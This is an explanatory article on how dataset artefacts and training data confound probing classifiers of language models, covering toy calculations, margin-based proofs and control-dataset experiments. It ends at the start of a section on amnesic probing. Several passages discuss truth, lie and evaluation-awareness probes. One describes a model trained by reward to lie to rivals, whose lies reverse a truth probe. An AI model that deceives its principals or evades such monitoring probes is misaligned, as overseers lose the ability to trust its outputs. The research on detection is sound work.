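# Dataset versus task confounds in probing studies of language models

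## What a probing study measures and where datasets enter it

In a probing study, researchers record a language model's internal states, the numbers it computes as it processes a collection of texts. They then train a small classifier, called a probing classifier or probe, to predict some property of each text from those numbers. The property is called the task label, and researchers take the probe's success as evidence that the model represents it. Early studies, from about 2015, looked for grammatical properties such as parts of speech, while more recent ones look for truth, deception or harmful intent.

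A study can only probe for a property such as truth by using a finite set of labelled texts, the probing dataset. Texts with one label may differ from texts with the other in ways unrelated to the property. They may be longer, use different words or come from a different website. Such features are artefacts of the dataset. An artefact that varies with the task label is a confound, because the probe can score well by using either the artefact or the property.

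In a hypothetical study, a researcher wants to know whether a language model represents the truth of statements. She copies 1,000 true statements from an encyclopedia and 1,000 false ones from a quiz site, where people wrote wrong answers to tempt players. Her probe labels 97% of new statements correctly. That accuracy could come from a representation of truth in the model's internal states or from the difference between encyclopedia prose and quiz prose.

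### Hidden states and probes

A language model cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector for every token, typically a few thousand numbers long, which is that token's hidden state. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, write the computation as

$$h_t^l = h_t^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^l(x_t) + \mathrm{MLP}^l(x_t)$$

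where $h_t^l$ is the hidden state of token $t$ at layer $l$. The layer starts from the previous layer's vector and adds two things: the output of attention, which brings in information from this token and all earlier ones, and the output of a small network (the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP). Since attention draws on everything earlier in the text, the hidden state of the last token can hold information about the whole of it, and many studies use only that vector. What it holds need not be meaning. Length, tone and punctuation are information about the text too.

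To train a probe, the researcher runs each statement through the model, stores the hidden state $h$ and leaves the model's own weights frozen. The usual probe is a logistic regression. It computes a score $s = w \cdot h + b$ and turns it into a probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ that the statement is true. Training finds the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

$$-\sum_i \left[ z_i \log p_i + (1-z_i)\log(1-p_i) \right]$$

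where $z_i$ is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, usually with a penalty on large weights ($L_2$ regularisation) to discourage the probe from fitting accidents of the sample. Geometrically, $w$ is a direction in the space of hidden states, and $b$ sets how far along it a statement must lie before the probe labels it true.

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, used a method typical of current work. They took 500 medical exam questions, paired each with its correct answer and one wrong answer, and had a language model write each question and answer as a textbook-style statement. They then asked four open-weight models of 2 to 8 billion parameters whether each answer was correct, and stored the hidden state at the last token of the question from every second layer. They trained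 a logistic regression probe on 80% of the facts and tested it on the 200 statements from the other 100 facts. Both versions of a fact stayed on the same side of the split, so that the probe was not tested on a question whose other answer had appeared with a label in training. For each model they report the layer that did best on the test set, which slightly inflates the score, though a median of eight layers came within the statistical uncertainty of the best.

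A held-out test set guards against memorisation but not against artefacts. In the invented case, the held-out statements come from the same encyclopedia and quiz site as the training statements, so any feature that identifies quiz prose in training also identifies it in the test.

### Accuracy and AUROC

Accuracy is the share of test examples that the probe labels correctly, and it depends on both the direction $w$ and the threshold that $b$ sets. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on how the scores rank the examples. AUROC is the chance that a random positive example, here a true statement, scores above a random negative one. A value of 1.0 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is what random guessing would give. Below 0.5, the probe tends to rank negative examples above positive ones. Changing the sign of every score turns an AUROC of $a$ into $1-a$.

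A probe's AUROC and accuracy can differ widely. Suppose a probe gives two true statements probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3, and two false ones 0.2 and 0.1. Both true statements score higher than both false ones, so AUROC is 1.0. But with the usual cut-off of 0.5, the probe labels all four false, so its accuracy is 50%.

This matters most when a test set contains only one class. Suppose the researcher tries her probe on 500 false statements that a newspaper later corrected, and it labels 450 of them true. The 10% accuracy has two possible explanations. Newspaper prose may push every score upwards, in which case true newspaper sentences would still score above false ones, and a few labelled examples would be enough to reset the threshold. Or the direction may be unrelated to truth in newspaper text, in which case no threshold will help. She can't tell which, because AUROC is undefined without true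 newspaper sentences to rank against the false ones.

Wang and colleagues report results of this kind. They trained probes to detect harmful requests and tested them on three other datasets: Dolly, which contains only harmless prompts, and HarmBench and AdvBench, which contain only harmful ones. One probe on Gemma-3-27b-it had 99.4% accuracy on held-out prompts from its own training datasets, 89.8% on Dolly and 0.0% on HarmBench. Much of the drop on HarmBench could come from a misplaced threshold, since the probe labels nearly everything harmless. But the probe also ranked some prompts wrongly. It flagged about 10% of the Dolly prompts and no HarmBench prompts, so it scored those Dolly prompts as more harmful than every HarmBench prompt. The AUROC for the pair could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 0.90.

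Threshold failures of this sort are common. In *Truth is Universal* (2024), a probe misclassified about 200 false statements about cities, although its AUROC on the same dataset was 1.0. For the logistic regression probes in that paper, the direction was more often the problem than the threshold. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), moving probes between 20 subject domains hardly changed average AUROC (0.952 within a domain, 0.943 across domains), but accuracy at a fixed threshold dropped to 0.556 in the worst cases.

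Resetting a probe's threshold takes only a few labelled examples, but it doesn't make a mediocre probe good. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) studies probes that predict whether a video model has seen enough of a clip to answer a question. On test sets with few positive examples, resetting the threshold using eight labelled videos closed 92.7% of the accuracy gap between the old threshold and the best possible one. But even the best possible threshold was less than three percentage points more accurate than always answering "not ready", and AUROC on those sets was only 0.65 to 0.76.

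AUROC does not depend on the choice of threshold, but the artefact can still inflate it. A probe that only distinguished the encyclopedia from the quiz site would have an AUROC near 1.0 on the researcher's held-out statements.

### What researchers infer from a high score

When a probe has high accuracy relative to a baseline, researchers usually infer that the model's representation encodes the property and that the probe found it, according to Stanford NLP's *Designing and Interpreting Probes*. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical survey of the method, Belinkov (2021) found that researchers treated good performance as a sign of a representation's quality, or of how readable or extractable some information in it is, often without defining these terms. They treated poor performance as a sign that the information was missing or unusable.

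*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) is a recent example. One of its four datasets consists of generated facts about capitals, chemical symbols, authors and planets, each with a true and a false completion (Paris or Berlin as the capital of France). Probes reach an AUROC of at least 0.998 on this dataset. Across all four datasets, linear probes and small neural networks differ by at most 0.01, and the paper concludes from this that the truthfulness signal in hidden states is effectively linear. The generated dataset's 400 items come from only 78 entries, about five per entry, so it matters a good deal whether a split by fact kept related items together.

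Stanford NLP's page gives a testable hypothesis that is narrower than the usual claim. The hypothesis is that the representation has features that predict the property, and that a given family of functions (say, linear ones), trained in a specific way on a specific dataset, can use them to predict the property in held-out examples better than it could from a baseline representation. In the invented example, this means that a linear function fitted to 1,000 encyclopedia statements and 1,000 quiz statements can sort further statements from the same two sources. The claim that "the model represents truth" leaves out the dataset. The same page compares this with photography, where a neural network can learn to classify a camera's pictures, but nobody concludes that the camera learned image classification.

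### Belinkov's notation

Belinkov's survey gives each ingredient of a probing study its own symbol.

| Symbol | Name | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| $f$ | original model | the language model |
| $\mathcal{D}_O$ | original dataset | the text on which its developer trained it |
| $f_l(x)$ | representation of input $x$ at layer $l$ | the hidden state of a statement's last token |
| $g$ | probe | the logistic regression |
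| $\mathcal{D}_P$ | probing dataset | the 2,000 labelled statements |
| $\mathrm{PERF}(g, f, \mathcal{D}_O, \mathcal{D}_P)$ | probing performance | 97% accuracy on held-out statements |

The performance figure depends on four arguments. A larger probe $g$ may memorise what a linear probe cannot. A different model $f$ computes different hidden states. The same architecture trained on a different $\mathcal{D}_O$ may have learned different things. Belinkov cites an experiment in which models needed less training data to encode syntactic and semantic properties than to encode commonsense knowledge. And if the researcher replaced her quiz statements with a new $\mathcal{D}_P$ of false sentences in encyclopedia style, the 97% could fall to 60% even with the same model, training data and type of probe. The sentence "this model represents truth" specifies $f$ and the property but omits $g$, $\mathcal{D}_O$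 and $\mathcal{D}_P$.

A probe's score also does not mean much on its own. Belinkov points out that whether 87.8 is high or low depends on the comparison. Researchers have compared probes with always guessing the most common label, with the same probe on a randomly initialised model, and with the same probe on arbitrary labels (a control task). At the upper end, they have compared probes with human performance or with a model built specifically for the task.

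### Datasets as stand-ins for tasks

In his section "Datasets vs. tasks", Belinkov points out that probing aims to study a model that performs one task using a classifier that performs another, but in practice both tasks exist only as finite datasets. He takes the point from *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, who observe that the field uses benchmark datasets as proxies for tasks. These proxies are imperfect. For example, a dataset whose true statements come from an encyclopedia and whose false statements come from a quiz site is a poor proxy for the task of telling true from false, and a respected benchmark may have the same fault in a less obvious form.

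Both the original dataset and the probing dataset can confound a probing study. Developers train different models on different original datasets, so comparing two models also means comparing their data. Belinkov wanted to see different architectures trained on the same $\mathcal{D}_O$, or one architecture trained on several, but found few such experiments. He wrote in 2021 that the effect of the probing dataset's size and composition was "not well studied". Some studies had reported results on several datasets for the same property, but he thought the effect needed more careful study.

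Researchers have since begun to examine the size and composition of probing datasets. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) surveyed common datasets and found that most held more than enough examples for the usual comparisons between models. Composition is the harder problem, since a million statements from the encyclopedia and the quiz site would be as ambiguous as two thousand. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) addresses it with test sets in which truth conflicts with something that often accompanies it. In one, the true statements are the less likely ones, and in another, truth conflicts with the beliefs of a character the model is playing. Reassuringly, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) estimates that a statement's wording alone predicts its truth at close to chance on most of the truth datasets it examines.

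Mishra and colleagues note that published studies disagree on whether truth probes work beyond their training data, and they attribute the disagreement to the tests. A new dataset usually differs from the old one in writing style, topics, difficulty and how the wrong answers were invented, so a fall in the probe's score could come from any of these differences.

### Three questions that a score runs together

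A researcher with a high probing score may be asking whether the hidden states carry the property, whether the probe reads the property or an artefact, or whether the model uses the property when it produces its output. A dataset confound bears most directly on the second question, whose answer doesn't follow from the answers to the other two.

A probing score gives the least direct evidence about whether a model uses a property. Belinkov calls this disconnect between probe and model a main limitation of the method, because the probe is trained after the model and its accuracy doesn't show whether the model's predictions depend on what the probe found. To test for that dependence, researchers change the hidden states and observe the effect on the output. Experiments in Belinkov's survey gave mixed results. Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) used a probe for subject-verb agreement to adjust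 hidden states, and the language model did better on sentences that test agreement. Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed properties such as parts of speech and found that removing a property with a high probing score did not necessarily harm language modelling much. Ravichander and colleagues used control datasets that make a property useless for the model's own task and found that probes can sometimes still predict it.

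It is easy to confuse whether the hidden states carry a property with whether a given probe reads it. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, separates the two with a small game. A prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu trained a probe for the true bit on conversations with allies only and tested it on conversations with rivals. On a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned through rewards to lie to rivals every time, the probe's AUROC at the final layer was 0.006. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same hidden states, so the states still carried the true bit.

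The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the better mix of conversations. The bit also appears explicitly in the prompt, so the probe may just be detecting a copy of it. Still, the true bit was recoverable from the hidden states all along, and an AUROC of 0.006 means the ranking was almost perfectly reversed.

The explanation lies in the labels. With an ally, the true bit and the answer that the game prescribes are always the same, so training a probe for either one uses the same labels and gives the same result. With a rival, the two are opposites. The encyclopedia and the quiz site put the researcher in the same position as the ally case. Her labels for "true" match the labels for "comes from the encyclopedia" in every row, so training on either set produces the same probe.

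## How a difference between datasets becomes probe accuracy

If every true statement in a dataset comes from the encyclopedia and every false one comes from elsewhere, the labels fit both properties equally well. Which property a probe uses then depends on how clearly each one shows up in the hidden states. A toy hidden state with two coordinates is enough to work out what happens.

Let the task label $z$ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, with equal numbers of each. Let the artefact $s$ be +1 for encyclopedia prose and −1 for quiz prose. The hidden state is

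$$h_1 = z + e_1, \qquad h_2 = 3s + e_2$$

where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). The first coordinate carries truth and the second carries the source, meaning the corpus or website from which a statement came. Both are equally noisy, but the source signal is three times as large.

A probe that used only $h_1$ would label a statement true whenever $h_1 > 0$. For true statements, $h_1$ has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, so the probe labels them correctly with probability $\Phi(1) = 84.1\%$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below $x$. By symmetry, its accuracy on false statements is the same. No probe can be more accurate using the truth signal alone.

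### An artefact that always agrees with the label

Suppose first that $s = z$ on every example, which is called perfect confounding. The average hidden state is (1, 3) for true statements and (−1, −3) for false ones. Since the noise is the same in every direction, the best linear boundary is perpendicular to the line between these two averages. The best probe's score is therefore $h_1 + 3h_2$.

For a true statement, this score has mean $1 + 3 \times 3 = 10$ and variance $1^2 + 3^2 = 10$. Accuracy on held-out statements from the same two sources is $\Phi(10/\sqrt{10}) = \Phi(3.16) = 99.9\%$.

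The researcher then tests the probe on a balanced dataset, in which each source contains as many true statements as false ones. On half of the examples $s$ still equals $z$, and accuracy there is 99.9%. On the other half $s = -z$, so the score of a true statement has mean $1 - 9 = -8$, and accuracy is $\Phi(-8/\sqrt{10}) = \Phi(-2.53) = 0.6\%$. Overall accuracy is 50.2%, which is close to chance. If every example has $s = -z$, accuracy is 0.6% and AUROC is about 0.0002, the same kind of reversal that Jayabahu found when he moved a probe from allies to rivals.

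### An artefact that agrees 95% of the time

Real datasets often have exceptions. Suppose $s = z$ in 95% of examples and the researcher fits the probe by linear discriminant analysis. The coordinates here are uncorrelated within each class, so this method weights each one by its class average divided by its variance within the class.

For $h_1$, the average over true statements and the variance are both 1, so the weight is 1. For $h_2$, the average is $3 \times (0.95 - 0.05) = 2.7$. The noise contributes 1 to its variance and the exceptions contribute $9 \times (1 - 0.9^2) = 1.71$, for a total of 2.71. The weight is $2.7/2.71 = 0.996$, so the probe weights the two coordinates about equally.

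Even with equal weights, the artefact influences the score more because its signal is three times as large. The score has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1 + 0.996^2} = 1.41$. For a true statement, its mean is 3.99 where $s = z$ and −1.99 where $s = -z$, which gives accuracies of $\Phi(2.83) = 99.8\%$ and $\Phi(-1.41) = 7.9\%$. The average accuracy is 95.2% in the original 95-to-5 proportions and 53.9% on balanced data.

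| Probe | Held-out data from the training sources | $s$ independent of $z$ | $s$ opposite to $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained where $s = z$ always | 99.9% | 50.2% | 0.6% |
| Trained where $s = z$ in 95% of examples | 95.2% | 53.9% | 7.9% |
| Uses $h_1$ only | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

A method that maximises accuracy on the training data will use the artefact because it predicts the label there, so the drop in accuracy isn't really due to linear discriminant analysis. The best possible classifier for the 95% dataset is nonlinear and limits the influence of $h_2$, but its accuracy would still fall from about 96% to about 66% on balanced data.

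### What the scores can and cannot reveal

A random held-out split shares the artefact, so more data or more cross-validation folds only make the estimate of 99.9% more precise. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) took each of three types of reasoning from a different benchmark, and their probe had 100% accuracy in five-fold cross-validation. They shuffled the labels 5,000 times to check that the result wasn't luck (p < 0.0002). Shuffling breaks the labels' links to both the benchmark and the reasoning type at once, so the test can't show which one the probe had found.

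The stronger artefact, $h_2$, also displaces the truth signal, $h_1$, because a probe that already uses $h_2$ gains little accuracy by adding $h_1$. Although $h_1$ alone gives 84.1% accuracy, adding it to $h_2$ raises accuracy only from 99.87% to 99.92% in the perfectly confounded dataset and from 94.9% to 95.2% in the 95% dataset.

Something similar happens in a real network. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained probes on an image model to detect 148 kinds of object. For horses, for example, they collected horseless images that the probe mistook for images of horses, and trained a second probe to tell these from other horseless images. Although the second probes never saw the object in training, they averaged 74% on the original task, against 81% for the ordinary ones, so things that accompany an object can account for most of a probe's accuracy. The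 two probes' directions were also similar (a mean cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means identical), but this is weaker evidence because the first probe was used to select the second one's training images.

A probe can fail on new data even when the property is present, as Jayabahu's second probe showed. If the researcher retrained her probe on balanced data, the weight on $h_2$ would fall to zero and accuracy would be 84.1%. Regressing out the source wouldn't fix the perfectly confounded dataset, though, because it would also remove the truth signal.

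### Why linear classifiers lean on the stronger feature

In the example, the artefact improves accuracy because $h_1$ is too noisy to separate the classes by itself. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe may use the artefact even when the property alone is enough to separate the classes.

Their result concerns the max-margin classifier, the linear boundary with the largest possible distance (the margin) to the nearest training example. Logistic regression without a penalty approaches the same boundary if it trains long enough on data that a linear boundary can separate. Such a boundary usually exists when there are more coordinates than examples. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues had 100 training images per object and could separate the training data perfectly for all 148 objects.

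The lemma makes these assumptions:

- The hidden states are frozen and centred at zero, and they keep the property and the artefact in separate coordinates.
- The property's coordinates alone can classify every training example correctly.
- Take the max-margin classifier that uses only those coordinates, and look at the training examples nearest its boundary. On these examples, the artefact's coordinates also separate the two labels.

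Under these conditions, a max-margin probe trained on all the coordinates gives the artefact a non-zero weight. The proof starts from the classifier that ignores the artefact and tilts it slightly. The tilt moves the boundary away from the nearest examples, where the artefact agrees with the label. The boundary may move closer to other examples, but those start farther away.

Four training examples are enough to show this. Suppose the true statements lie at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and the false ones at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The first coordinate classifies all four correctly, with a margin of 1. The second coordinate, the artefact, agrees with the label on only two of them, but these are the two nearest the boundary $h_1 = 0$. The boundary $h_1 + h_2 = 0$ is 1.41 from all four points, so the max-margin probe uses it and weights the coordinates equally. This probe would mislabel a new true statement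 at (0.5, −1), which the first coordinate alone classifies correctly.

The lemma proves only that the weight isn't zero, so the harm could be slight. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, show that it can be severe. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 coordinates. One coordinate was the noiseless label. Another was ten times as large and agreed with the label in 90% of examples, and the rest were pure noise. The model classified all its training data correctly. On test data where the large coordinate agreed with the label only 10% of the time, its accuracy was below 40%, although using only the noiseless coordinate would have given 100%.

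The model had used the large coordinate for most examples and memorised the exceptions from the noise. Puli and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the artefact will contribute more to the score than the perfect feature if the exceptions make up less than a tenth of the data, there are enough coordinates relative to the exceptions, and the artefact is large enough. A probe trained on a few hundred texts, with thousands of coordinates per hidden state, has plenty of coordinates for memorising exceptions this way.

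A penalty on large weights pushes the same way. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, rewrite the usual $L_2$ penalty in terms of how much the hidden states vary along each direction:

$$\tau \sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

Here $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty, $\lambda_k$ is the variance along direction $k$, and $v_k$ is how much the probe uses that direction after rescaling it to unit variance. For the same $v_k$, a direction with nine times the variance adds a ninth as much to the penalty. In a bird classification task where the background usually matches the species, accuracy on the worst-affected group rose by 13.5 percentage points when they rescaled all directions to equal variance before training. On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which negation words are the artefact, the change was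 not statistically significant. Artefacts therefore often have high variance, but not always.

Stopping training early can also leave weight on the artefact. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, study a dataset like the four points above, but with all the examples equally far from the clean boundary. The max-margin classifier gives the artefact no weight there, but gradient descent still picks it up, because the first step moves the weights along the average of label times input. In the 95% dataset above, that step gives weights in the ratio 1 to 2.7 and a balanced accuracy of 50.3%. Over later steps, the artefact's share of the score, relative to the property's, shrinks only in proportion to $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is training time, so going from $t = 1{,}000$ to $t = 1{,}000{,}000$ just halves it.

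Enlarging a feature does not always make it "stronger" for a linear probe. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) enlarged one feature relative to another and found that linear models were hardly affected, while networks with even one nonlinear hidden layer shifted towards the larger feature. This result probably differs from that of Puli and colleagues because the classes overlapped and enlarging a feature also enlarged its noise. With overlapping classes and little or no penalty, a linear probe responds to the ratio of signal to noise, which the 3 in $h_2 = 3s + e_2$ represents. With separable classes or a substantial penalty, the feature's size matters as well.

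Some evidence suggests that artefacts may account for more of the variance in a network's internal states than other features do. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report an easy feature, the value of a single bit, and a hard one, whether the sum of four other bits was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance in their internal states. A plot of the two main directions of variation showed only the easy feature. If language models behave in the same way, the number of answer options in a prompt could well account for more of the variance in hidden states than the validity of an argument. However, these were small networks trained on artificial tasks, and the bias sometimes reversed. One type of image network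 represented shape more strongly than colour, even though colour was easier to learn.

### Kinds of artefact found in practice

Most of the artefacts that researchers have reported or tried to control fall under a few headings.

- Source: each class comes from its own corpus or benchmark, as in the study by Sahoo and colleagues.
- Answer format: two of their benchmarks offer four answer options and the third offers two. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) raises the same problem for probes meant to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested, since test prompts usually have the layout of a benchmark.
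- Length: according to *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025), which cites earlier work by Nguyen and colleagues, test prompts are typically longer than the prompts of ordinary users.
- Vocabulary: in MultiNLI, words such as "nobody" and "never" are more common when the second sentence contradicts the first, as Kumar and colleagues note.
- Topic: harmful requests might mostly concern weapons and harmless ones cooking. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) guards against this by building its probe from 16 pairs of prompts matched in topic, style and length.
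- Sentence template: a script might write every true statement as "Paris is the capital of France" and every false one as "The capital of France is Berlin".
- How the labels came about: if researchers obtain lies by instructing a model to lie, the instruction itself separates the classes.

Datasets often differ in several ways at once. Text from a quiz site has its own typical length, vocabulary and phrasing, so a researcher who equalises length may not remove the differences in vocabulary and phrasing.

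The last kind is easy to overlook because it may not be visible in the statements themselves. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* found signs that some earlier truth probes had partly learned to detect whether the model was complying with its instructions, which correlated with telling the truth in their training data. One of these probes, tested on Gemma 4, had a near-perfect AUROC on the three test sets where truth conflicts with compliance, likelihood or a character's beliefs. The same probe's AUROC was 0.171 in another test, where the system prompt alone did not indicate whether a response was truthful.

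## Confounds from the data the model was trained on

Even a probing dataset without artefacts doesn't show why a model represents a property. Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a general language model to grade quiz answers, then uses such a dataset to train a probe that can tell from the model's hidden states whether a statement is true. The model may have learned to represent truth from grading answers, or earlier, from its general training text. It may not even use that representation to grade answers. The probe could score the same in each case, so its score alone doesn't show that grading taught the model to represent truth.

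The confound here comes from the original dataset, the data on which someone trained the model.

### Control datasets

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy tested whether models encode a property because their task requires it. The task was natural language inference, which is deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it or does neither. Earlier researchers had trained sentence encoders (networks that turn a sentence into one vector) on the MultiNLI dataset and found that a probe could predict the tense of the main verb from the vectors. That result does not by itself show that the encoders learned tense because it helped them judge the sentence pairs.

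To test this, Ravichander and colleagues built a control dataset in which tense was the same in every example, so it could not help a model tell one answer from another. They parsed MultiNLI automatically and kept only the pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. They also built two other control datasets, one in which every sentence had a singular subject and one in which every sentence had a singular object. Belinkov writes the original dataset as $\mathcal{D}_O$ and the control dataset as $\mathcal{D}_{O,z}$, where every example has the same value of the property $z$.

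The control datasets are much smaller than MultiNLI. The past-tense one has 69,652 training pairs, while MultiNLI has 392,702. Training an encoder on less data could by itself lower a probe's score, so the fair comparison is with encoders trained on MultiNLI samples of the same size in which the property still varies. The probing dataset contained both values of each property, and its training and test parts shared no target words, so the probe could not succeed by memorising the tense of particular verbs.

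The table gives probe accuracy for one of the encoders, a recurrent network (a BiLSTM) that processes the sentence in both directions and averages its hidden states. Chance accuracy is 50%.

| Training data and initial word vectors | Tense | Subject number | Object number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample of MultiNLI, pretrained vectors | 82.93% | 79.53% | 76.11% |
| Control dataset, pretrained vectors | 82.79% | 78.81% | 75.48% |
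| Full MultiNLI, pretrained vectors | 82.48% | 76.53% | 72.29% |
| Full MultiNLI, random vectors | 61.40% | 67.68% | 63.87% |
| Sample of MultiNLI, random vectors | 63.75% | 68.50% | 63.89% |
| Control dataset, random vectors | 63.07% | 69.12% | 63.77% |

The first two rows are almost identical. Across all four types of encoder and all three properties, making the property useless for the task lowered probe accuracy by an average of 0.8 percentage points, and at most 2.6. The control encoders had also learned their task. The control averaging BiLSTM judged 65.1% of past-tense test pairs correctly, compared with 63.5% for its counterpart trained on mixed tenses.

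The automatic labels for tense and number matched those of an established probing benchmark on only 88% to 89% of sentences, so the control probably left some present-tense sentences in the past-tense dataset. With those sentences present, tracking tense could have helped the encoders slightly on their training task.

### Information from an earlier training stage

The encoders' initial word vectors came from GloVe, which other researchers had computed from how often words occur near each other in a large body of text. Such vectors can already distinguish "walk" from "walked". The encoders therefore had two original datasets, and a researcher who attributes the whole probing score to MultiNLI overlooks the text used to compute GloVe.

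When Ravichander and colleagues replaced the GloVe vectors with random ones and trained on the full MultiNLI, probing accuracy on tense fell from 82.48% to 61.40%. The margin above chance shrank by about two thirds for tense and by between a third and two fifths for the other two properties. Some of this loss may have occurred because the encoder represented sentences less well overall, since its accuracy on its own task also fell, from 70.1% to 63.3%.

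The same mistake is easy to make with current language models, which usually go through several stages of training on different data. The researcher with the quiz-marking model could run the same probe on the model from before the extra training. If the score is already 97%, the extra training did not create the representation of truth.

### Incidental encoding

The last two rows of the table are harder to explain. Even when the model has no pretrained vectors and its task gives it no reason to encode tense, the probe still predicts tense correctly 63% of the time. Ravichander and colleagues call this incidental encoding and studied it using artificial strings that they fully controlled.

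The premise and the hypothesis were strings of the letters *a* and *b*, up to 30 letters long. The premise entailed the hypothesis if both began with the same letter. They then inserted the letter *c* somewhere after the first letter, following one of four rules:

- in a random half of the strings
- in premises that begin with *a*
- in premises and hypotheses that begin with *a*
- in both strings whenever the premise entails the hypothesis

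A recurrent network trained on 20,000 such pairs learned the task, and a probe then predicted from its string vectors whether a string contained a *c*. Encoding *c* helps the network under the fourth rule, where *c* reveals the answer, but not under the first, where *c* is irrelevant. The probe still did considerably better than chance under all four rules.

A recurrent network has to process every letter in the string, and training penalises it only for wrong answers, not for keeping useless information. Capacity seems to affect how much it keeps. Networks with fewer hidden units (the range was 10 to 600) did about as well on the task, but the probe recovered less information about the irrelevant letter from them. Larger probes did not reliably recover more.

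Ravichander and colleagues conclude that a negative probing result can be more informative than a positive one. If no probe can find tense in a model's hidden states, the model is unlikely to be using tense at that point.

They tested only recurrent networks and an encoder that adds up word vectors, and left transformers, the architecture of current language models, to later work. Their construction also suits classification tasks with a few possible answers. A model that predicts the next word can use almost any property of a sentence, including tense, so it is hard to find a property that is useless for its task. The result applies most directly to models trained further for a narrower purpose.

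### Measuring what training data contributes

A more direct approach is to train the same kind of model on different data and compare the probe scores. Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) varied the amount of data in *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, the experiment on syntax and commonsense knowledge that Belinkov cites. They probed twelve versions of RoBERTa, an early transformer language model, trained on 1 million to 1 billion words of Wikipedia and self-published books. They also probed the standard RoBERTa, trained on about 30 billion words, and three untrained copies.

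A curve fitted to scores across ten probing tasks reached 90% of the possible improvement with fewer than 20 million words of training data. Syntactic properties needed about 10 million. The exception was a commonsense knowledge test in which the probe must identify what a pronoun refers to, where the score rose substantially only between 1 billion and 30 billion words.

The late rise in that exception could come from the kind of text as well as the amount, because the standard RoBERTa was also trained on news and web pages, and the smaller versions were not. This confound affects the syntax probe results less, because almost all of the improvement occurred among models trained on samples of the same two sources.

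Sahak, Zhu and Rudzicz (2023), in *A State-Vector Framework for Dataset Effects*, varied the kind of data instead, though only in a later training stage. They describe a model by a list of probe scores, its state vector $S$. If $I$ stands for the training the model has already had, the effect of a further dataset $X$ is

$$E(X) = S([X, I]) - S(I)$$

Two datasets may also change each other's effects. The interaction is what remains after subtracting the separate effects from the joint one:

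$$\mathrm{Int}(X, Y) = E([X, Y]) - \big(E(X) + E(Y)\big)$$

Their motivating example uses two imaginary sets of reviews labelled positive or negative. In one set, all positive reviews share a sentence structure that no negative review has. In the other, positive reviews are in the present tense and negative ones in the past. A model trained on either set alone could rely on that set's artefact, but a model trained on both might rely on words such as "good", which predict the label in both sets. Probes for sentence structure and tense would then score lower than the effects of each set alone suggest.

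Sahak and colleagues trained RoBERTa and BERT, a similar model, on six standard datasets cut to 2,490 examples each, and measured nine properties. Training on CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, raised the score of a probe that detects swapped words by 6.4 percentage points in BERT and 9.2 in RoBERTa, averaged over different prior training. This makes sense because swapping words usually makes a sentence ungrammatical. But training on SST-2, a dataset for judging sentiment, lowered the same probe's score by 2.0 points in BERT and 4.4 in RoBERTa, although sentiment has no obvious connection with word order.

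The two datasets also interacted. CoLA raised RoBERTa's score on swapped words by 5.78 points when added to the initial model and by 13.08 when added alongside SST-2, an interaction of $13.08 - 5.78 = 7.30$ points. Perhaps CoLA had more room to raise the score because SST-2 had lowered it.

MRPC and STS-B are datasets with nearly the same task. In MRPC, the task is to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, and in STS-B it is to rate how similar they are on a scale from 1 to 5. In BERT, seven of the nine probe scores changed significantly with at least one of the datasets, but only two did so with both. In RoBERTa, five scores changed significantly with at least one dataset, and only one did so with both. How training on paraphrases affects a model's hidden states therefore depends on which paraphrase dataset the researcher chose.

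The effect also depends on the model. Of the 54 combinations of dataset and property, 33 showed a significant effect in at least one of the two models and only 13 in both, though all 13 went in the same direction. The datasets were small additions for models that had already learned from billions of words, so the results are only weak evidence of how the choice of the main training corpus affects probe scores.

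### Amnesic probing

Comparing training datasets shows where a representation came from, but not whether the model uses it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) remove a property from the hidden states and measure how much the model's predictions worsen. If a model uses part-of-speech information to predict words, it should predict worse when that information is removed.

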